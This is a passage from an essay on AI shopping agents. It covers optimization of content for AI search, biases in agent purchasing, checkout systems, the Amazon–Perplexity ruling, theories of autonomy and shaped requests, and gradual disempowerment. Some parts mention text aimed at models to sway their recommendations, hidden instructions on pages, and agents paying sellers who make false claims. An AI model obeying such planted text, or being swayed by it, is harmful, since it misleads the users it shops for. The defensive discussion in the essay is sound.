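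In SAGEO Arena, a test that included the retrieval step, rewriting the body of a page reduced its final citations by about 6 percent. C-SEO Bench tested 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area and found clear improvements in three. The gains also shrank as more competitors used the same methods. The evidence that optimization brings more visitors is weaker still. On one website, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after optimization, but visits to unchanged pages grew 3.5-fold over the same period.

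In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product on a live website. The versions had the same specifications and nearly the same price, and differed mainly in their descriptions and reviews. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17 percent of the time. Versions written with the most successful method, which keeps revising the text according to how models rank it, came first 76 percent of the time on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini.

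These numbers overstate what a real seller could expect. The researchers gave each system links to the pages, so they didn't test whether it would find them, and they had tuned the winning method partly on ChatGPT's rankings. The advantage also varied with link order and model. On Gemini, with equal prices, the winning method came first 83 percent of the time when the links were in random order, but less than 30 percent in either of two fixed orders. When Kong and colleagues gave the same text directly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, it usually ranked the heavily optimized version last and the original near the top.

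### Better information or misleading text

A boot maker that publishes its boots' pressure and running time is optimizing for agents, but it also helps the runner. Martinez suggests four tests for telling such optimization from manipulation. The facts must stay true when the text is rewritten for agents. Any statistics, reviews and references must be genuine. The text must inform readers and contain no hidden instructions to the model. It must also disclose its commercial purpose and not invent faults in rival products.

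Some standard optimization methods fail these tests. Kong and colleagues followed published instructions for adding statistics, and those instructions allow hypothetical figures. An automatic checker found unsupported numbers, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention", in all 80 descriptions they produced. The invented figures did little to help the seller in the main comparison, where these versions came first for at most 11 percent of brands on any of the three live systems.

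Martinez cites an experiment in which a more aggressive form of manipulation, text aimed at the model, raised its recommendations of a fictitious camera from 34 to 59 percent. Sellers may not need such methods, though. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports a rewriting system that beat adversarial methods for visibility without making the search engine's answers worse. If that result holds generally, sellers lose little by being honest. Agents still need defences against sellers who try to manipulate them.

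### What shopping agents choose

Once an agent has a shortlist, its choice depends on things the user never mentioned. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI models in a mock online shop, where they bought products such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges across about 500 pages per product type.

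The table shows how one change would affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The figures for position follow from the researchers' estimates, assuming the other products stay where they are.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
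| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents were less likely to choose a product labeled as sponsored, whereas labels made no significant difference to the people in the book experiment. But sponsors usually buy a better position along with the label. By the same estimates, a sponsored place in the top row would still raise Claude's chance of choosing the product from 10 to about 25 percent.

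The shop has more influence than the advertiser, because it awards the badges and arranges the page. A seller with the "Overall Pick" badge could charge 65 to 138 percent more, depending on the model, without becoming less attractive to the agent. A shop that earns a percentage of each sale might be tempted to give the badge to a more expensive product.

Sellers can also influence the agents by rewriting product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average. In three-quarters of cases the share didn't clearly change, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

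The agents in these experiments were told that the user hadn't specified any requirements and that they should choose what would suit "a typical person". In separate tests, the same three models almost always respected a stated budget, colour or brand. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but telling them to ignore position had little effect. A more detailed request therefore gives the shop and the seller less influence over the choice.

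The study had no human shoppers for comparison, and people also favour products at the top of a page. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. But in November 2026, Kong and colleagues found that link order still affected GPT-6's results. The best-performing version ranked first for 74 percent of brands when its link was listed last, and for 94 percent when its link was listed first.

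### When sellers use agents too

If the boot maker also uses an agent, the two agents can exchange questions and offers before anyone pays. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft-led study, simulated such markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one, customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants with particular dishes and amenities. The researchers scored each purchase as

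U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is the value to the customer of getting everything requested, and F is 1 if the restaurant provides it all and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants empanadas and free parking, worth $20 together. A restaurant that offers both for $9 gives a benefit of $11. One that charges $8 but has no parking causes a loss of $8.

Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they received the three best matches from a perfect search. They did worse with ordinary search. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

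The main reason may be that agents accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and almost never chose the third. Responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a restaurant could gain more from a faster agent than from better food. Some models also sent money to businesses that made false claims about themselves, while others mostly did not.

Developers could probably reduce the bias by making an agent collect several offers before it can pay. The simulated businesses also had no reputation to lose, since each market ran without a record of earlier purchases.

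### Checkout

Agents have been slower to start paying for things than to start recommending them. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 but soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). On November 13, 2026, OpenAI tried again with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that an agent can pay without seeing the user's card details, and that every purchase requires a security check. The wallet is so far available only to American Pro subscribers, who must approve each purchase.

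Other companies are building rival systems. Qiu and Mei list Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, Microsoft's Copilot Checkout and Perplexity's Instant Buy. In *Meta's Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026), PYMNTS reports that Meta's new AI app, Muse, reached the top of Apple's app ranking in ten days. PYMNTS expects companies to compete next for users' passwords, inboxes and payment details.

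Jarboe (2026) reports in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* that orders through AI have grown 15-fold on Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. But the firm QAwerk found in tests that many shops' checkouts, product data and refund systems weren't ready for agents.

Because the runner must approve the purchase, he has a last chance to stop a bad one. His approval does less to correct a biased search, because he sees the boots the agent chose and probably knows little about the ones it passed over.

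### Can a shop keep agents out?

A shop that earns money from advertising has a reason to dislike AI agents that give little weight to ads. It can also raise more respectable objections, such as security. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user, became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

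In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. Rijo (2026) explains the reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon's. American computer-crime law punishes a person who gains access without permission. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who entered Amazon's site.

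The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

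The case has gone back to the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. The ruling may not protect agents that contact a shop from a company's own servers. It also settles only the question of access to shops, so an assistant that counts as the user's tool in this legal sense can still favour products that benefit its developer.

### A loyal agent or a captured one

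An agent that serves only its user could make much advertising useless, because it doesn't feel inadequate when it sees a professional athlete in an ad or hurry when stock is low. Allouah and colleagues tested a badge showing how many items were left, a common way to rush human buyers, and it didn't make any of the three models they tested more likely to buy. An agent can also read hundreds of reviews and check every price, which few people would do for toothpaste.

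But even a perfectly loyal agent starts from the user's request. If a video feed has already persuaded the runner that he needs recovery boots, the agent will help him get a good pair at a fair price. Sellers might respond by spending less on persuasion in the shop and more on influencing what people ask their agents for, especially on getting them to name a brand. Agents almost always follow such instructions, so naming a brand would exclude every rival.

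A biased agent can do more damage than a biased shopper because it makes the same mistake for everyone who uses it. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model for 45 percent of its fitness-watch purchases, while GPT-4.1 chose it for about 25 percent. If a million people left the choice to their agents, switching from one model to the other would move about 200,000 sales without any change in what people wanted. An update to Gemini also moved many sales between products and reversed its preference for the bottom row. Competition between agents would limit such effects, since they often disagree. Kong and colleagues found that any two of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok picked the same top product for only 49 to 66 percent of brands.

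Ad blockers also promised to act for their users, and they show how companies can gain control of such a tool. Gamba and colleagues describe how the company behind Adblock Plus, with perhaps 100 million users, in 2011 began letting "acceptable" ads through by default and charging larger advertisers for admission. Google, which sells advertising, later changed its Chrome browser in a way that limited what blockers could do, citing security and speed. Chrome users who wanted full blocking could still get it by switching to Firefox.

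The same could happen to shopping agents, through fees from sellers or control of the systems they depend on. Many agents now connect to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Gamba and colleagues point out that platform companies make up the governing board of the foundation that oversees it, and user organisations have no formal standing there. They stress that its rules are still new enough to change.

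Neither outcome is inevitable, and one agent could easily combine them by ignoring a seller's countdown timer but trusting the shop's badge. Experiments so far suggest that agents weaken some traditional advertising methods and give more influence to whoever ranks the products or trains the model.

### Purchases that look like preferences

After the runner's agent buys a pair of boots, the shop records the sale much as if he had compared the boots himself. Suppose a shop sells eight equally good pairs and gives one the "Overall Pick" badge. By Allouah and colleagues' estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, that pair would get about 29 percent of the agents' purchases and each of the others about 10 percent. The shop's records would show a clear favourite that no customer had preferred. If the shop gives the badge to its best-selling pair, the same boots will keep getting it.

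The records can then affect what other systems recommend. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that recommenders built on transformers, the design behind most language models, can turn small differences in popularity into much larger differences in recommendations. As a simple illustration, suppose that a recommender divides purchases between two pairs of boots in proportion to the square of their past sales, and that a company retrains it on the results after each round. A pair that starts with 55 percent of sales will have 60 percent after one round, 69 after two and 83 after three.

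Han and colleagues also find that when users follow AI suggestions and platforms retrain on the resulting purchases, recommendations can narrow over time, with the least popular products disappearing first. The result is theoretical, and a company could counteract the narrowing by showing people a wider range of products. But a company that measures only how well its system predicts purchases may not notice the narrowing, because the system is getting better at predicting choices it helped to make.

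Returns and complaints would correct some of these errors, such as boots that don't work, but they would rarely reveal that a pair was slightly worse than one the runner never saw. In McAllester's automated economy, where purchases count as votes on what to make, factories would then produce more of whatever the agents happened to favour.

Shops and developers could make the records more informative by storing the original request with each sale and marking which details the agent supplied. The runner's order would then show that he wanted recovery boots for under $300, but not whether he preferred that brand.

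## When does a shaped request still carry a person's authority?

The runner approved the order for his recovery boots, and a shopping agent normally needs no other permission. If an advertisement or the agent itself made him want the boots, whether his approval is still enough depends on why approval normally counts.

A person's request carries authority partly because his money and body are his own, and his right to run his own life includes making foolish purchases. He usually knows better than the agent what would do him good, so his request is evidence about his interests. People can also predict and correct a system that does what they ask more easily than one that decides for itself which wants to satisfy.

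Influence does the most damage to a request's value as evidence. Suppose a share b of runners would benefit from recovery boots. If r₁ is the chance that one of these runners asks for a pair, and r₀ is the chance that any other runner does, then

P(benefit | request) = b·r₁ ÷ (b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₀)

Suppose 30 percent of runners would benefit from boots. Of those runners, 60 percent ask for them, as do 10 percent of the rest, so 72 percent of the runners who ask would benefit. If a campaign raises those request rates to 80 and 60 percent, only 36 percent of those who ask would benefit. That is not much higher than the 30 percent among all runners, so an agent learns very little from a request about whether the runner would benefit.

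A man who falls for a weak argument still has the right to decide what to do with his money. But that right doesn't cover everything he appears to choose. If someone lies to him about what he is signing, his signature does little to show that he agreed to it. Philosophers of autonomy have tried to say when a choice is really a person's own, but each of their main answers has difficulty accounting for shaped requests.

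### Endorsing one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. On his account, people act freely when they act on desires they endorse. His example of someone acting on a desire they don't endorse is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wishing to be moved by a different desire. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this idea to recommendation algorithms. It gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire.

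This test picks up something that records of behaviour don't show. As Brown points out, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, nobody can tell from watching a smoker light up whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may like it, hate it, or have paused because her husband spoke to her, so the pause barely counts as a decision, let alone a request.

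The runner's request for boots passes the test easily because the influence that produced the desire also produced his endorsement of it. Months of clips have taught him to see himself as a serious runner, and a serious runner is glad to care about recovery. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, and held that if a person identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how he came by it. This view has some merit, because nobody chooses the upbringing that formed their values. But it means that a campaign can undermine people's authority by changing only what they want, yet leave it intact by going further and also changing what they want to want.

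### How the desire arose

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagined two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because of values she has developed over her life. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, until her dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. She now works as hard as Ann and is equally happy with her priorities, so Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both. Mele argues that Beth isn't autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to weigh and revise her own values.

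In 1991, John Christman proposed a test that relies more on the person's own view of how her desire developed. The test is whether she resisted that development, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on it without self-deception or some influence that blocks reflection.

To apply Christman's test, someone could show the runner a log of his video feed, including why the ranking system chose the gear clips. If he doesn't mind what he learns, the desire is probably his own, while anger would be some reason to doubt it. But he will judge the log with an outlook the feed helped shape. Christman's condition about clear reflection would rule out hypnosis, but it is hard to apply to a feed that changed only what the man saw, not how he reasoned.

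People can also resent a process and still value what it gave them. A pianist may think her childhood teacher was cruel and still love the piano, and it would be odd to tell her the love isn't hers. Mele's idea of bypassing applies clearly to brainwashing, but with advertising it becomes a matter of degree. The runner could have thought critically about the clips but mostly didn't.

Still, looking at history has an advantage over looking only at endorsement, because a persuader can't change the past along with the person. In practice, though, it is hard to find out what happened. A company may have detailed records of what its own systems showed the runner, but nobody has such records for the rest of his life.

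### Wanting only what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He called the resulting preferences adaptive, and thought they deserve less weight because the lack of options produced them without the person noticing. He contrasted them with deliberate efforts to change one's desires, such as when a man decides to learn to be content with his old shoes.

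Elster also suggested telling adaptation from learning by checking whether the preference reverses when the options change. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and prefers the city wherever she is, has probably learned something about herself. If she prefers whichever place she is stuck in, she has probably adapted.

An AI service that narrows what people see may also change what they prefer. If an assistant always offers to replace a broken appliance and never mentions repair, its users may come to prefer new appliances. Mentioning repair a few times would be an easy way to find out how firm that preference is. Students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else did may also have grown fonder of it than they would have if leaving had been easy.

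The runner's case is different, because advertising more often makes people want what they don't have. Elster called such wants counteradaptive, but a test for resignation isn't much help with them. Adaptation can also be sensible. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted to her circumstances, and she would be right to resent an assistant that treated her request for a pool timetable as suspect.

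### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum look at the influencer's methods instead of the state of the person's desires. According to Brown, they see manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. They discuss a leaked Facebook strategy document, which described how the company could work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "a failure". An advertiser could use this information to reach a teenager when she was feeling worst about herself, and she would not know why the advertisement had appeared then.

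This account explains why a label matters, and it suggests a remedy, which is to reveal the influence and let the person decide again. The book experiment did roughly this, and most of the people who had kept a book stood by their choice. The experiment can't show whether deciding again restored their authority over the choice, or whether the assistant had persuaded them so well that the disclosure came too late.

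Influence can weaken a person's control even when it is open. A companion chatbot that pleads with its user not to leave hides very little, and a gambler can see that the casino wants his money. Concealment therefore can't be the only thing that makes a request defective. An influence can also stay hidden even when a company displays the word "Sponsored", since many of the people who saw that label didn't understand what the assistant was doing.

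### Void, voidable and merely regretted

For centuries, courts have decided when a signature counts without trying to establish whether the signer's desire was authentic. In English and American law, an agreement is void, meaning it never had any effect, if, for example, a person signed it because someone tricked her into thinking it was a completely different kind of document. It is voidable, meaning it stands unless she cancels it, if she understood what she was signing but agreed because of a lie, a threat or undue influence. If she simply made a bad bargain, the agreement is valid and she is bound by it.

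The doctrine of undue influence comes closest to the problem of shaped endorsement. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, given its superior most of her property, and left some years later. She had made the gifts willingly, out of devotion, and the superior had not deceived her. The English Court of Appeal nevertheless held that she would have been entitled to recover what remained, because the superior held a position of influence over her and she had acted without independent advice. She lost because a majority thought she had waited too long to reclaim it. Nathaniel Lindley, one of the judges, explained that the doctrine was meant to save people from being victimised by others, not from their own folly.

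The court looked at the relationship, the size of the gift and the lack of outside advice. Other people could check all of these, so the court didn't need to know whether Miss Allcard's devotion was truly hers. English courts now presume undue influence only where one person trusted another and the transaction is large or strange enough to need explaining. Buying a $280 pair of boots wouldn't qualify, but a user who signed over her savings on the advice of a trusted assistant might be in a similar position to Miss Allcard.

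Medical law draws similar distinctions. A patient has not consented if the surgeon performs a different operation from the one she agreed to. If she understood the operation in broad terms but the surgeon failed to mention a serious risk, courts usually treat the consent as real and the surgeon as negligent. A patient who knew the risks and had a bad outcome did consent, even if she regrets the operation. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that doctors must also disclose research or financial interests that might affect their judgement. The doctor in that case had developed a valuable cell line from his patient's tissue without telling him.

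The idea of a voidable agreement is particularly useful for AI services. An agent that is unsure about a request often doesn't have to decide whether the want behind it is genuine, because it can comply in a way that leaves the person free to change their mind. For example, it can choose a shop with free returns or a subscription without a minimum term. This won't help when the result can't be undone, as with a wasted evening or a dose of a dangerous drug.

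### Who did the influencing

The runner's desire for the boots could come from his assistant, the assistant's developer, a boot maker or his running club. It may feel the same to him in all four cases, but the assistant's reasons for relying on it differ.

A request that the assistant produced can't serve as a check on the assistant. The assistant's own influence is also the easiest kind to address, because the company can inspect the conversation and change how the assistant behaves.

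Much the same is true if the developer caused the influence through the assistant's training or instructions, even if the assistant has no information about it. Employees can repeat a misleading sales script in good faith, but the company that wrote it can't treat the resulting orders as independent approval of its product.

Contract law has a helpful rule for influence by a third party. If an outsider's lie led someone to buy, American courts generally let the buyer cancel, unless the seller acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the lie, and has already delivered or otherwise relied on the deal. An assistant can't investigate every advertisement its user has seen. But if it reads a boot maker's claim that its boots prevent injuries, and has good evidence that the claim is false, it is no longer like a seller who had no reason to know of the lie. It is also meant to act for the buyer,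 which seems a reason to expect more of it than of a seller.

Ordinary culture is usually the least worrying source of shaped wants. Most wants are learned, as Hayek said, and a runner's friends, books and rivals influence him in different directions without adapting to whatever makes him buy. Companies have promoted some customs, as De Beers did with diamond engagement rings, but an assistant shouldn't distrust a want for that reason alone, because it would then have to distrust most requests for help with a wedding.

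### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's own fixed rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Text that a model finds in web pages or files has no authority by default. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, defines Claude's principals as those "whose instructions Claude should give weight to". These are Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users, with trust falling roughly in that order. Claude should treat instructions in an email or a search result as information.

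Both companies therefore rank an instruction mainly by who gives it, not by what led that person to give it. An agent should ignore hidden text on a web page that tells it to buy boots, but if the page persuades the runner to type the same instruction himself, the instruction has a user's authority. This ranking is a sensible defence against hijacked agents, but it does nothing about shaped requests.

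OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or upgrades for the company. In one of its examples, a user on the free plan is short of money and asks about upgrading, and the right answer is that the free plan may serve her well. The assistant must also "never attempt to steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether through manipulation, hiding facts or selective emphasis. But developers get broad latitude, and in another example a shop's assistant steers customers towards the shop's own products. The rules are therefore stricter about the assistant's own agenda than about the agenda of a business that deploys it.

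OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list for the August 2026 update to the Model Spec concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, not whose instructions count.

The two documents differ somewhat on long-term interests. If a request seems to conflict with a user's broader goals, OpenAI wants the assistant to mention this briefly and then "respect the user's decision". For example, if a user who has been saving for a house asks for a resignation letter because he plans to quit tomorrow, the assistant should remind him of the house before drafting the letter. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh a user's immediate desires and deeper goals alongside their autonomy and long-term flourishing.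 They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and say that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection".

That is very close to Frankfurt's test and has the same weakness. Someone who has come to depend on a warm chatbot like those Kirk and colleagues tested may, on reflection, endorse that dependence. Askell and colleagues partly guard against this by also telling Claude to avoid fostering dependence when it can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in the person's interest. They also tell it to show users who rely on it for emotional support that it cares about their having other support. Inferring what is in someone's interest requires a judgement about what is good for them, and critics of paternalism object to such judgements.

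### The paternalism objection

Outside influences shape everyone's wants, so anyone who wants to overrule a request can find something suspicious behind it. A woman's wish to join a convent, a teenager's taste in music and a poor man's lottery ticket could all fail some test of authenticity. The designers of an assistant would be most likely to doubt the wants they don't share. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 about rulers who bully people in the name of those people's "real" selves, and a theory of authentic desire can easily be used to justify this.

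The objection is even more serious for AI than for a meddling relative, because a single rule about which wants deserve an answer could apply to a billion people. An assistant that refused to sell boots to the runner because his desire for them wasn't authentic would have more power over demand than the advertiser did. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow a chain of command. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

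The assistant also knows little about his life. Perhaps the boots have become a joke with his daughter, or he simply likes gadgets. Asking him to justify himself is insulting even if he has no good answer. People who are refused help can also turn to a less scrupulous service. Anthropic says users should be treated "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", and the freedom to decide means little if it covers only desires that would hold up under philosophical examination.

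The objection seems right as an argument against refusing requests merely because someone shaped them, but it has much less force against restrictions on the person or company doing the shaping. Lindley's distinction between folly and victimisation applies here. A rule that stops an assistant from exploiting a man's insecurity doesn't treat him as incompetent, and he remains free to buy the boots. Telling him a relevant fact that a seller left out gives him more control over the decision. The objection also assumes that an assistant stays out of the matter by doing what he asks, but an assistant that talked him into asking is already involved.

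### Four requests

An assistant with doubts about a request can comply, offer information, ask again or decline. Asking again can affect the answer, even though it may seem the most respectful choice. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people's preferences varied with whether they chose between options, rated them or put a price on them. The timing of the question matters too, because people often plan to wait for a better reward while both options are far off, then take the earlier one once it is available. And since people tend to value an option more after choosing it, someone who has just approved a purchase will probably approve it again. OpenAI adds that constant requests for confirmation can train users to say yes automatically.

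The table shows how the four accounts of autonomy would probably judge four shaped requests.

| Request | Does the person endorse the want? | Would the person object to how it arose? | Did narrow options produce it? | Was the influence hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots, after a labelled ad | Probably | Probably not | No | Mostly not |
| Boots, after the assistant that sells them recommended them | Probably | Quite possibly | Perhaps, if it left out alternatives | Yes, if it didn't disclose its stake |
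| One more bet, from a compulsive gambler | No | Perhaps | No | Not necessarily |
| More of the music a service has recommended for years | Yes | Hard to say | Perhaps | Partly |

Suppose the runner sees a labelled advertisement for boots below an answer about his calves, thinks it over, and asks his agent to order a pair. The agent should comply, because this is an ordinary purchase. But it should first tell him anything important he may not know, such as evidence that the advertisement's main claim is false, because consent based on a lie is recognised as defective. The usual approval before payment is enough, and more questions would only be a nuisance.

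The case changes if the assistant recommended the boots, earns a commission on them, and is then asked to order them. Silent compliance is the worst response, since the assistant would be treating a request it had worked to obtain as permission. It should at least disclose the commission and mention the cheaper options, including stretching and rest. But this information comes from the same adviser that made the sale, and disclosure did little in the book experiment. Asking the runner again has the same weakness unless the runner has had time to think or has heard from someone else.

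Declining to handle the sale is more reasonable in this case than it first appears, because the assistant can still tell the runner where else to buy the boots. A judge who owns shares in a company similarly hands a case involving it to a colleague. The runner loses a little convenience but is still free to buy the boots. If the recommendation was honest and nobody stood to gain from it, the assistant can place the order itself.

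A compulsive gambler might ask her assistant to keep her gambling under $50 a week and then, at two in the morning, after losing the $50, tell it to deposit another $200. Both requests are her own. Under OpenAI's general rule, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source, which would favour the deposit. But she set the limit to bind herself at moments like this, and OpenAI tells its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, often called Ulysses contracts, to authorise treatment they expect to refuse when ill.

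Complying at once would defeat the limit. The assistant should remind her of the limit, but this may achieve little because she already knows about it. Asking her again the next morning is much better, if she agreed to the delay when she set the limit, because the urge may have passed by then. Declining until then is also defensible, because she gave the assistant that job. Without an earlier instruction, the assistant has far less evidence to judge by. Many hours of play may reflect compulsion or enjoyment, and the willing gambler, who has no wish to stop, doesn't fail Frankfurt's test.

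Danger to the user can justify not carrying out a request. OpenAI gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The assistant should encourage rest and a talk with someone the user trusts instead of searching for flights. The reason is the user's apparent mania, not where the wish to see Iceland came from.

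The last request comes from a woman whose music service has recommended songs to her for ten years and who now asks for more of what she loves. No single recommendation formed her taste, and nobody can know what she would like if she had never used the service. It would be silly for the service to ask whether she really likes the music, and worse to refuse, so it should play what she asks for.

Brown tells the story of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian themes. The recommendations may have helped her understand herself. On his account, they gave her a reason to question her sexuality but didn't settle the answer for her.

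Informing the person is more useful here than challenging the request, especially if the service explains why it recommends what it does. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one and starts to avoid her conservative relatives, but the algorithm may be showing her the posts because of her neighbourhood. A one-line explanation beside the first few posts could have prevented the mistake without making her defend anything she had asked for.

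## Could an economy answer only human requests and still stop serving people?

An assistant handles one request at a time, and each purchase it makes may be defensible. Millions of such purchases could still add up to an economy that does people much less good than it might. A rule that all economic activity must trace back to a human request would, if everyone obeyed it, stop machines from producing only for one another, but it might not keep the economy useful to people.

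### Why economies have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so neither could neglect people for long. People also exert deliberate control when they vote or choose what to buy. If AI systems do most of the work, firms and governments will need people less, and people will have to rely more on voting and buying to keep those institutions serving them.

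People may lose influence as buyers at the same time. Those who lose their wages have less to spend, and those who still have money may leave more of their choices to AI systems. However, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that deferring to an assistant disempowers a person only if it leads to false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values.

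In the past, cultural ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. A community that taught its members not to farm would starve, but if machines did the farming, the teaching could survive for as long as people found it appealing. AI systems can also shape what people want by writing their songs and acting as their friends. Hayek trusted neighbours' example to teach people what to want, but that is less reassuring if companies' AI systems supply much of the example.

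*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may not notice such a change. People know when they lose a job, but they judge a drift in their tastes by their new tastes and may see nothing to complain about, so boycotts and protest votes may never begin. This is a real difficulty, but it would apply equally to changes for the better. Few people today would want their great-grandparents' tastes back. To tell a harmful drift from an ordinary one, researchers would have to look beyond approval, at things such as debt, sleep, health and friendships.

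In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described an earlier form of this worry, in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which slowly leads to catastrophe. Purchases are very easy to measure, but it is usually harder to measure whether they benefited the buyer.

### What the critics say

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), objects that wages aren't the only income. If machines do all the work, the money goes to their owners, who by default will be people. AI systems may then make most films and songs, but people will still decide which ones to pay for. Davidson agrees that some products will exploit psychological weaknesses, but he expects their victims to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing.

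Jan Kulveit replied below the essay that economists tend to take wants as given, although culture largely creates them. Whoever makes the culture therefore has some control over buyers, however rich they are. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that make the culture. But most owners want their systems to earn money, and the owners of clickbait sites have shown little concern for what their readers come to want.

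Kulveit also pointed out that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, although the king no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends the money. A shopping agent could similarly buy everything in the runner's name while he decided very little. Another commenter thought the example of the king supported the critics, because English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed, and Charles I was executed after fighting to keep his.

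In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Her parents can usually change what she wants, often by explaining consequences or showing her something new. The law allows parents to influence a child's taste in food but forbids some other kinds of influence, and Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection. The comparison probably understates one danger, since most parents love their children and a shop has no such motive. It also makes adult buyers seem too much like children, when adults have money, friends and the option of shopping elsewhere.

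Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, although people who feel pushed often resist. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and unions in creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to respond to AI in different ways. This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline, but it is weaker against a gradual change in tastes, which is harder to notice than a loom replacing a weaver.

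Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require either AI that doesn't do what people want or power that ends up with a few people. A rule that the economy must answer only human requests wouldn't protect most people in the second case. If a thousand people owned nearly everything, an economy could follow that rule and still ignore almost everyone else, without any persuasion.

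### A simple model

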